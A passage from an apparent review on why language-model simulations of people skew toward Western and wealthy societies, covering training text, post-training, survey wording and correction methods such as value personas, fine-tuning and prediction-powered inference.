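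The prompt made the model an assistant that decides for the user, rather than having it answer as the user would. These thresholds are therefore evidence of how a model might treat people in different countries, not of the models' predictions about how patient Africans or Europeans are. A simulation would need a persona prompt that puts the model in the user's place, and human answers to the same offer, but no people took part in this experiment.

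He and colleagues compared the thresholds with existing national data using R², the share of the variation between countries that a straight-line relationship explains. Patience scores from human surveys explained 7% to 30% of the variation, depending on the model. Average income or consumption explained 24% to 84%, with the highest figures for DeepSeek and GLM. In these two models, the value placed on an hour seems to depend mostly on what people in the country earn.

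The weak relationship with patience is not clear evidence of error. Patience surveys are about waiting for a larger payment, while the appointment question is about the price of an hour in a waiting room. A patient person with a high wage could reasonably demand more for that hour than an impatient person with a low wage. Economists commonly estimate the value of time as a fraction of earnings, so some difference between countries is reasonable.

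But income does not fully explain the thresholds. When He and colleagues predicted them from national output per person, adjusted for local prices, on average only 28% of Asian countries and 24% of South American ones had thresholds above the prediction, compared with 53% of African and 52% of European countries. The models' answers thus tended to put a lower value on time in Asia and South America than economic output there would suggest. Whether people there would have accepted those refunds is unknown, but offering them the same choice in their own currency would be a straightforward way to find out.

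## Finding out what causes the skew

When Chinese prompts made GPT-4o's simulation of people in Nanjing worse, Song and colleagues suspected that the model had learned from too little Chinese text. Scarce text is one of four common explanations for dominant-culture skew. Each of them could make a simulated Kenyan answer like an American, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Why the answers are skewed | What we should see if it is right |
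|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | The corpus has too little text about a society, so the model falls back on what it learned about others | Accuracy rises with the amount of text about the society, whoever wrote it |
| Content | The corpus has text about the society, but outsiders, officials or a small elite wrote most of it | Equal amounts of text from different authors have different effects |
| Post-training | The people who give feedback and the companies that set the rules come from a few countries | The skew appears or grows between the base model and the assistant, and depends on the developer's country |
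| Survey method | The questions, answer options or prompt language produce the skew | The skew disappears when the same model does a different task |

Several of these causes could operate at once, so researchers also need to know how much each contributes.

### Changing the text a model learns from

The strongest evidence that text shapes a model's answers comes from Waight and colleagues, who studied Chinese state media. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping. They searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, the open corpus described earlier. To compare two documents, they counted the five-word runs in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 for identical documents and 0 for documents with no run in common.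 They treated a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an audit that looked only for official web addresses would have missed most of them.

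Commercial models had also memorized distinctive phrases from this material, but that shows only that the text was in their training data. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment:

1. They started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese text.
2. They continued its pre-training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind. These were government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same period, or CulturaX pages without state-coordinated text.
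3. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and gave each copy the same post-training on English instructions.
4. They asked each copy 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text.

After 6,400 scripted articles, the new answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model with 64,000 CulturaX pages answered that it is, while the one with 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy.

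The three versions were trained on the same number of documents in the same language, received the same post-training and answered the same questions, so scarcity, post-training and the survey method cannot explain why scripted news had the largest effect. The effect might be smaller if the same articles were scattered through a full corpus, because the model was trained on the Chinese text at the end of pre-training, and later text probably influences a model more than earlier text.

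Waight and colleagues could not repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they looked for indirect evidence. If Chinese state media had influenced those models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt, translated so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no better than chance. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% with Claude Sonnet to 88.2% with Claude Opus.

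The pattern also appears outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that little of the text in that language comes from elsewhere. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. This held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The evidence is only correlational, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways.

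These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues have since rerun several of them on current models. Across 38 countries, local-language answers tended to favour the government more where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). Every current model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and they completed memorized phrases from state media much more often than the older models had.

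These findings concern how favourably a model describes a government. Waight and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate Chinese people or compare the answers with what Chinese people think, so the added text might have made Llama better or worse at simulating respondents. The dominant voice in their study is also a state, whereas the skew towards WEIRD societies comes from millions of authors who do not coordinate with each other.

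The researchers expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text, phrase their main ideas consistently, and write in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Western writing about family or trust is abundant, but it is not consistently phrased, and much of it is in English. Such writing probably also shapes simulated behaviour, but this experiment does not show it.

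### Tracing answers back to the corpus

If the training corpus is open, researchers can also search it for the source of a model's answers. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* with OLMo-7B, a base model whose corpus anyone can search. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar ones about clothing. They collected 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures.

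Suppose the model names miso soup for Japan. To find out whether it had learned this link from the corpus, Li and colleagues searched for documents that mention both, and scored each document's relevance to Japan:

relevance = log₂(mentions of Japan / mentions of all other cultures)

A document with six mentions of Japan and three of other countries scores log₂(6/3) = 1. A document with a score of 0 or more counted as evidence if "Japan" and "miso soup" were close enough for the model to have seen them together. One with a score between −1 and 0 counted only if they were within about two sentences of each other. The researchers then calculated the share of documents about miso soup that counted as evidence for Japan, and did the same for every other culture for which the model had named the dish. If Japan's share was far higher than the rest, they classed the link as memorized.

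On average, memorized links made up only 4.1% of the model's answers about food and 0.8% of those about clothing. Most answers named things the model gave for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Memorized links made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more foods and clothes the model had linked to it, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

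The model also attributed some cultures' foods and clothes to others. For example, it described South Koreans wearing kimonos. It misattributed foods and clothes more often when they came from cultures with more text on the topic, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

The scarcity explanation predicts this result, which also suggests how compression could arise. A model that knows little about two societies describes both in the same general terms, or in terms of a third society that it knows better. Post-training cannot have caused the result, because OLMo-7B had none, and a questionnaire cannot have caused it either. But these are correlations from one small model, and a preference for rice is weak evidence about trust or fairness. Cultures with few documents may also have a larger share written by outsiders, in which case the correlations would partly reflect what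 the documents say, not just how many there are.

More text does not always help, however. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, gave models passages in Arabic and in English translation and asked them to pick out the name of something, such as a town or a dish. In the Arabic passages, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of Western place names but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In the English translations, it found 99.9% and 98.6%, so most of its difficulty with Arab places came from reading Arabic rather than from not knowing them.

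Naous and Xu counted how often names appear in mC4, a public web corpus that they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text. Scarcity can explain why accuracy was poor for some very rare names, but not why it also fell for Arab names that appeared more than a million times. Many of these common names are also ordinary words. For example, the name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while an Arabic spelling of "lasagna" has only one meaning. Some Arab names are also common words in Persian or other languages that use the Arabic script.

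How a model divides text into tokens makes this worse. When a frequent word is a single token, the model receives the same token whether the word names a town or means "proposed". Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, did worse on names that are also common words. The problem was most obvious in a model trained only on Arabic, so removing Western text would not have solved it.

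Finding a name in a passage is very different from imitating a person, but the results add a cause that the four explanations leave out, namely how a model processes a language. As in the cooperation games, a difference between languages may reflect poor comprehension rather than different values.

### Models built outside the West

If the skew came from American developers and the people they hire to give feedback, models from Chinese companies should answer more like Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested ten Chinese and ten American models on 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable and on a questionnaire about six moral values. It used cosine similarity to compare their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American participants, after standardizing the answers of each person and each model so that a habit of giving high ratings would not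 affect the comparison.

All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Chinese prompts and Chinese personas reduced the gap only slightly. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, although Chinese participants rated it as less justifiable than Americans did.

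The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the survey questions because even the average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. All 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more strongly than that, so this bias in the measure does not explain the whole result.

These results count against a simple version of the post-training explanation, in which each company's model acquires the values of its home country. They do not rule out post-training as a cause, because Chinese companies may use American methods or train on text generated by American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did the latter with GPT models. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, which could raise the models' scores on care for others. That value accounted for most of the difference on the moral questionnaire. The study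 discusses these possibilities, along with the large share of English text online, but tests none of them.

Where a model comes from makes more difference when the subject is politics. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. Models from Western countries described people known for supporting equality, minorities and human rights more favourably than models from Arab countries did. The language of the prompt also mattered. Since the models wrote freely before rating anything, a standard questionnaire can't have produced these differences.

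The two studies are compatible if governments and companies intervene more in political answers than in answers about divorce or casual sex. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Companies could do this without changing the corpus. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. But Buyl and colleagues warn that the causes are hard to separate, because a developer's region also affects which text it collects and which languages it supports. For instance, YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up more of its corpus.

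Evidence from other regions is thinner. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues on six models built for Indian languages. The models' answers were no closer to Indian values than those of Western models, and the average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the six. Shahid suggests that a developer's location matters only when its training text is largely separate from Western text, which is rarely true of a model that works in English.

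Shahid's experiment compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi whose training included Arabic text. Each model held 140 conversations in English about the Middle East and the West. Claude scored the conversations from 0 to 3 on seven patterns that the literary scholar Edward Said criticized in Western writing, such as describing Middle Eastern people as passive. Falcon reproduced these patterns more strongly, with an average score of 2.18 compared with 1.73 for GPT-4.

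Falcon is also far smaller than GPT-4, and small models tend to write in cruder generalizations regardless of where they were developed. Shahid acknowledges that a Western model of the same size might score just as badly. Both models scored about 2.5 for treating Western ideas as universal, which is a more informative result. But this result also depends on Claude's judgement, since no independent human raters checked the scores.

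### Wealth and internet use

"Western" may also be the wrong word for the people the models resemble. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues measured each of the five parts of WEIRD separately for 64 countries and territories. For example, they used average years of schooling for "educated" and national income per person for "rich". They then used the Wasserstein distance to compare GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 World Values Survey questions with those of each population.

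All five measures were associated with a closer match. When Qi and colleagues put them into one regression, only two remained statistically significant predictors. Wealth had the larger standardized coefficient (−0.47, where a negative number means a closer match), and being Western had a coefficient of −0.32, which was only just significant. The model matched several East Asian populations and Russians fairly closely, so a researcher who tests a model on Japan as the "non-Western" case could be too optimistic about how well it matches Nigerians.

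A shortage of text from poorer countries might explain this, since people in rich countries write more online. Qi and colleagues had no access to the training text, so they used internet statistics instead. The number of internet users in a country did not correlate with how well the model matched its people. However, that number is a poor measure of how much text comes from a country. India has hundreds of millions of users, yet Dodge and colleagues found few Indian pages in C4. Internet freedom, which covers obstacles to access, censorship and violations of users' rights, accounted for roughly a quarter of the association with wealth. That fits the content explanation, because censorship changes what people publish as well as how much.

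Wealth might also matter for reasons unrelated to the corpus. Companies may recruit people from richer countries to give feedback. Or richer populations' answers may be easier to match, as Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest for everyday norms. The study also used one old model, because newer ones refused more questions and assigned nearly all their probability to one answer.

### Weighing the explanations

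The survey method is the least convincing explanation for the direction of the skew. Changing the wording or answer order can move a model far on the cultural map, but the Western lean persisted across different questionnaires and with Russian prompts. OLMo-7B also gave minor cultures generic clothes or clothes from other cultures in a task that involved no survey. The method affects how large the skew looks, and sometimes which country appears closest to the model.

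The skew probably comes from both a scarcity of text about some societies and the content of the rest of the training data. A model that only lacked information about Kenyans could be wrong in any direction. Its errors lean towards Western or rich societies because those societies wrote most of the text that fills the gap. The training corpus is therefore the most likely source of the lean, which would also explain why Chinese and American models share it, if they learned from much of the same web text. This is still partly a guess, because the only experiment that changed the training text measured opinions of a government rather than simulated social behaviour.

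Post-training clearly has its own effect. In Ziaei's comparison of one model's training stages, the gap in spread between WEIRD and other countries appeared after instruction tuning. Post-training can also override the training text on subjects a company or government cares about. It is harder to tell from finished models whether post-training moves the average answer towards Western values, because models with similar training text have often had similar post-training.

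### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to train the same model on controlled mixtures of text and test it before and after post-training. For Kenya, they could train three versions from scratch on the same total amount of text. The first would get little text about Kenya. The second would get ten times as much, all written by foreigners. The third would get as much as the second, but written by Kenyans and matched for topic, language, date and length.

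They would then copy each version and post-train one copy with feedback from Americans and the other with feedback from Kenyans, using the same prompts. The invented results below give the average error, in points on a scale from 1 to 10, when the models estimate Kenyans' survey answers:

| Text about Kenya | Before post-training | After American feedback | After Kenyan feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
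| Little | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Ten times as much, by foreigners | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Ten times as much, by Kenyans | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Before post-training, adding foreigners' text lowers the error by 0.3 points, which is the effect of having more text of that kind. Replacing it with text by Kenyans lowers the error by another 0.6 points, which is the effect of content. Post-training with American feedback shrinks this advantage to 0.3, so it would have hidden half of what the model had learned from the Kenyan writers. With Kenyan feedback, the advantage rises slightly to 0.7. In this example, someone who tested only the model with American feedback would conclude that it hardly matters who wrote the text.

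To measure the effect of the survey method, the researchers would repeat the tests with the answer options reversed, in English and Swahili, and with a task that doesn't use a questionnaire, such as the ultimatum game. They would also need to train each version several times from different random starting points, because a difference of 0.3 could otherwise be due to chance. Because they would control the corpus, they could also delete every page that reports the survey's results, so that the model could not reproduce them from its training data.

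The Kenyan experiment would be expensive to run. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch on different mixtures but found it prohibitively expensive, so they added text to an existing model instead. A cheaper version of the Kenyan experiment could do the same, but mix the new documents with ordinary text so that the model does not see them all at the end. Training small models from scratch would also cost less, though they might be too weak to imitate anyone well. The experiment also needs a society that has written enough to fill the mixture with the most insider text. Nobody could collect ten times as much text by the Hadza themselves, so researchers could not test whether it would help.

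## Trying to correct the skew

Few research teams can change the text a model learned from, so most attempts to correct the skew start with the prompt, which costs almost nothing to change. At greater expense, researchers can add information about real people or retrain the model. They can also leave the model as it is and correct its estimates with data from a small sample of people.

### Naming the country and changing the language

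The two easiest remedies are to name the country in the prompt and to write the prompt in the country's language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compares them using two DeepSeek and four OpenAI models. The models answered a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who described national cultures with six scores, including individualism and avoidance of uncertainty. Luther and Brown added up the differences between each model's six scores and China's. The table gives the totals for all six models.

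| Prompt | Total distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,350 |
| Chinese, no country | 1,145 |
| Chinese, naming China | 1,059 |
| English, naming China | 948 |

Naming China in an English prompt reduced the models' distance from China by 30%, and switching to Chinese without naming China reduced it by 15%. Doing both reduced it by only 22%, so naming China worked better in English. Even after the 30% reduction, the models' distance from China was well above their distance from the United States when an English prompt named no country (655). The DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under every prompt.

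In a second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the same researchers tested eight models on six countries. Naming the country in the prompt brought seven models closer to the six countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance, for example, fell from 1,037 to 792. But Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six. When prompts named France, the eight models' total distance from it rose from 1,310 to 1,489. All eight ended up closer to the United States than to France, as if the prompts had specified little more than a Western country.

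The exact distances are not very reliable. Hofstede's formulas include constants that researchers choose, and Luther and Brown set them to centre the models' scores on 50, so testing different models or countries would change the distances. With no country named, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States in one study and 97.1 in the other, although the studies also differed in wording and sample size.

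A model's answers may vary by language without reproducing the differences between the countries where those languages are spoken. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked one model for moral judgements in several languages and compared its answers with data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The answers varied by language, but the differences between WEIRD and other countries were smaller than in the surveys, while the differences within each group were about right.

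The errors depended on the topic. In every language, the model judged offences against civic duty strictly, and its judgements on personal and bioethical questions stayed close to those typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied too much. A researcher who saw only that the answers changed with the language could easily mistake the change for cultural knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues found modest gains from local-language prompts, while Song and colleagues found losses from Chinese ones, which also suggests testing each language against human data before using it.

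Both remedies address prompts that don't make clear whom the model should imitate. They can bring out only what the model has already learned about a country, so gaps in the training data remain.

### Debate between simulated cultures

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, tried to get several cultures into one answer:

1. Five copies of a model receive Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian personas, and each answers the question.
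2. Each copy reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping what is distinctive.
3. A final request to a model merges the five revised answers into one.

This takes 11 requests per question instead of one, which is still little computing. The researchers tested it on 100 questions about food, festivals, manners and other customs. Eight language models judged whether each answer favoured a culture. For GPT-4o in English, the average share of answers judged free of bias rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. When a panel of judges given cultural instructions voted instead, the share rose from 69% to 86%.

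These scores depend heavily on the judge. The share of GPT-4o's ordinary answers rated unbiased was 10% with one judge model and 99% with another. The panel's judges also had cultural personas much like the debaters', so they may have favoured the kind of answer a debate produces.

A bigger problem is that debate is meant to produce neutral answers, and no real population is culturally neutral. A Jordanian asked what to serve guests might say mansaf, a lamb dish, instead of listing dishes from five regions. Tan and colleagues also found that Chinese prompts moved the bias towards East Asia without removing it. They count this as a failure, but someone simulating Chinese people would want the shift if it matched what Chinese people say. Debate may make an assistant less parochial, but casting a model as an African debater gives it no new information about Africa.

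### Personas built from survey answers

A country's name leaves the model to guess what kinds of people live there. Abels and colleagues replace the guess with survey data:

1. They draw a respondent from the target country's World Values Survey sample and take that person's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map.
2. They replace each answer with a sentence beginning with "You". A language model writes these sentences in advance, with an instruction not to imply more than the answer does. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality, for example, may not be conservative in other ways.
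3. They put the ten sentences in a persona prompt, ask a different survey question and record the model's probability for each answer.
4. They repeat this for many respondents and average the probabilities.
5. They calibrate the answers, which means adjusting their spread without changing their average.

The last step is needed because raising a model's temperature also moves its average answer. Abels and colleagues add a second factor to cancel that movement:

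qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βk)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for answer k, qₖ is the adjusted probability and T is the temperature. A program finds the β that keeps the average unchanged. To avoid using the answers they wanted to predict, the researchers chose T using the human data on all the other questions.

In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 raised the average answer from 1.36 to 1.65. With β = −0.58, the average returns to 1.36, and the probabilities of the answers 1, 2 and 3 become 72%, 20% and 8%, close to the original 73%, 18% and 9%. But the standard deviation is now 0.62, slightly below the original 0.64, so the adjustment has added no spread.

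Flattening the probabilities works better when a model puts too much probability on a middle answer. Probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% become 16%, 68% and 16%, and the standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.57. Even then, the answers for a single persona still have one peak, so a simulated population will split into opposing camps only if its personas already disagree.

Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, are at the extremes of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas gave smaller errors than naming the country or listing a person's age, gender and other background details. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana that are poorly represented in training text. Calibration then brought the spread of answers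 much closer to that of real people.

Adding the country's name to the ten sentences made only a modest difference, so the survey supplied most of the useful information. Errors were larger when the sentences were not worded to guard against broader assumptions about the person.

These results probably make the method look more general than it is, because the test questions came from the same survey as the personas. How important God is to someone is a strong clue to how important religion is in their life, but a weaker clue to how they would divide money with a stranger. The method also requires a survey of the population, which rules it out for many of the groups that training data covers least.

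### Personas built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected far more information about each person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

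In a 2026 revision of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each participant and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They removed the questions being tested from that information.

| Source of the answer | Answers matching the participant's (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
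| Claude, given demographic facts | 60.4 |
| Claude, given other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4 |
| Claude, given both | 72.8 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5 |

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) criticizes how the original version of the study presented its accuracy. That version reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but a program that picks the most common answer to each question already scores 59.3%. Simulations given demographic facts closed about 5% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, while those given both the interview and the survey closed about 67%.

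The richer prompts also raised spread retention from 0.70 to 0.87. In the five experiments, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large with demographic facts and 4.9 times too large with the richer prompts, which is still too inaccurate for planning a study.

Interviews did not help with economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey, while always predicting the sample's average choice gave 0.28. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that maximize earnings. Someone's life story evidently did not help the model predict how generous they would be when it cost them money, so interviews are a poor remedy for skew in simulated bargaining or cooperation.

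Repeating the study elsewhere would be expensive. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. These payments came to about $63,000, before the costs of recruitment and the second round. At the same rate, samples of this size in twelve countries would cost about $760,000. Researchers could pay less in poorer countries, but they would have to translate the interview, check the speech recognition in every language and reach people without a reliable internet connection.

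Shorter interviews might reduce the cost. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. However, a random fifth of a long interview covers more topics than its first 24 minutes would. All the participants were also American and spoke English, and a model may understand less from a life story told in Amharic. (Three of the researchers founded the simulation start-up Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it.)

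### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on answers from 170 experiments and tested them on another 40. The full collection contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers in the 40 unseen studies, with every answer scale converted to a range from 0 to 1.

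| Source of the answers | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Human data resampled at random | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than an even spread of answers. Fine-tuning reduced its distance by 26%, about two-thirds of the way to the resampled human data. Its accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, as expected when answers become more varied.

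The benefit was much greater when the new task resembled the training data. Training reduced the distance for another of the models, Llama 3 8B, by 71% on new conditions within experiments it had trained on. All of these participants were American, and a population missing from the training data is likely to benefit less. Training on survey answers can even narrow the range of a population's simulated answers, as Ziaei found for Nigeria.

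Centaur, a model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, was similarly uneven. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, it explained from under 10% to over 90% of the variation in human data, depending on the task.

For populations with few existing surveys, collecting the training data may cost more than the computing. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that reduced the real data required by 53% to 69% by training a model on how answers differ between groups. This would help a researcher who has several hundred local interviews, but not a researcher who has no interviews.

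### Regional text and feedback from more countries

Training a model on more local text would address the scarcity of such text, and choosing local authors would also address what the text says. Waight and colleagues showed that added text can change a model's opinions of a government, so the approach is plausible. But Luther and Brown say that attempts to build models for Sweden and Japan had limited results, and the Indian-language models that Shahid discusses were no closer to Indian values than Western models were. A regional model may still learn mostly from translated or international text. Corpora such as CulturaX and FineWeb2 do make the approach easier to try.

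Developers could reduce the skew from post-training by gathering feedback from people in more countries, such as Kenya, and adjusting the training to improve results for the groups a model serves worst. Kenyan raters would have to judge whether an answer sounds like something a Kenyan might say, rather than whether they like it. Most Kenyans would probably prefer an assistant that condemns wife-beating, and training on that preference would make the model worse at simulating the Kenyans who condone it.

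### Correcting an estimate with real answers

A researcher who needs only an average can leave the model's bias in place and measure it against real people's answers. Statisticians call this rectification, or prediction-powered inference. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to behavioural research, treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra, possibly informative, observations.

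Suppose a researcher wants Kenyans' average answer to a question on a scale from 1 to 10. She simulates 1,000 people and gets an average of 4.0. She then interviews another 100 people, chosen at random from the same population, and their answers average 5.2. When she simulates these 100 people, their simulated answers average 3.8. The simulation was 1.4 points too low for them, so she adds 1.4 to the first average and gets a corrected estimate of 5.4.

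The corrected figure is higher than the 5.2 from the interviews because the simulated answers of the 100 people were 0.2 below those of the other 1,000. If the simulation is informative, the interviewed people probably had slightly lower views than the rest of the population. If it isn't, the 0.2 is noise, so the researcher should give it less weight. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use the formula

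estimate = λ × (average of the 1,000 simulated answers) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) for the 100 people,

where λ is the weight on the model. A λ of 1 gives 5.4, and a λ of 0 ignores the model and gives 5.2.

The best λ depends on r, the correlation between the real and simulated answers of the same people. Let N be the number of simulated people, n the number of interviews, and s the standard deviation of the real answers. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

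variance = (s² / n) × (1 − r² × N / (N + n)).

The first factor is the variance from the interviews alone, and the second shows how much the simulation reduces it. If r = 0.5 and the real and simulated answers have the same spread, the best λ is 0.5 × 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.45. The estimate is then 0.45 × 4.0 + (5.2 − 0.45 × 3.8) = 5.29. With s = 2.5, the margin of error falls from 0.49 to 0.43, as if the researcher had interviewed 129 people instead of 100.

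| Correlation r | Best λ | Interviews it is worth | Interviews it is worth if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 104 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 129 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 180 | 143 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 379 | 333 |

The benefit is small unless the correlation is high, because the formula squares the correlation. At 0.28, the higher of the two correlations that Suchecki and Florès found in Europe, the 100 interviews would be as informative as 108, and simulating a million people instead of 1,000 would add the equivalent of less than one more interview. A model that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing, since its answers cancel out of the formula. Trusting a weak model fully (λ = 1) is worse than not using it.

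Krsteski and colleagues tested this on three questions, about Americans' diets, living standards and opinions of the Supreme Court. They used four small or inexpensive models and four ways of simulating people, two with persona prompts and two with fine-tuning. The four methods had average errors of 35% to 86% before correction, and 2.8% to 5.4% after correction with 100 real answers and the best λ. They summarise the bias of purely synthetic estimates as 24% to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model.

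This is mostly due to the 100 people, since interviewing a random sample gives an unbiased estimate without any model. The average λ was only 0.05 to 0.30, depending on the question. The simulation added precision equivalent to 1% to 14% more interviews. With λ fixed at 1, every method was less precise on average than interviews alone.

Other results are similar. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) puts the gains so far at up to about 15% and attributes this limit partly to how unpredictable people are. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), however, reports one setting where the gain was equivalent to nearly 50% more participants. By the formula above, that would require a correlation of about 0.58.

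Simulations may be more useful for deciding how many people to ask each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied two large American datasets in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*. The best value of λ, the weight given to the simulated answers, was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of 133 in the second. Correction alone reduced the squared error by 3.6% in the first and 1.5% in the second.

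They then used past surveys to predict how much uncertainty the model would leave on each new question, and assigned more respondents to the questions where they expected more uncertainty. For example, a question with four times as much remaining variance as another should get twice as many respondents. Together with correction, this reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%. Some of the gain may come from asking more people about divisive questions, which doesn't require a language model. The method also needs an archive of similar surveys, which many countries lack.

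Correction works whatever caused the skew, but the real sample has to represent the population. If the 100 Kenyans are all students in Nairobi, the corrected estimate will describe students in Nairobi. A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for a subgroup. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Researchers also need to use different people for fine-tuning and correction, because a model can look more accurate than it is when tested on people whose answers it was trained on. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers between the two, the bias was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction.

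The correction changes only the estimate. The simulated Kenyans still give the same wrong answers, so the method doesn't help someone who wants them to bargain with each other or answer follow-up questions. The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | What it requires | Cause it addresses | What improves | What remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country | A few words | A prompt that names nobody | Averages for many countries | Can backfire, as for France |
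| Local language | Translation | Survey method; content, if locals wrote the text | Sometimes the differences between societies | WEIRD and other countries still too similar; some estimates worse |
| Cultural debate | 11 requests per question | Western default answers | Neutrality, according to AI judges | Does not imitate any population |
| Calibrated value personas | A values survey of the population | Scarcity | Averages and spread, especially in countries with little text | Untested on behaviour |
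| Interview personas | Two hours and $60 per person in the US | Scarcity | Individual answers and spread | No gain in economic games; tested only on Americans |
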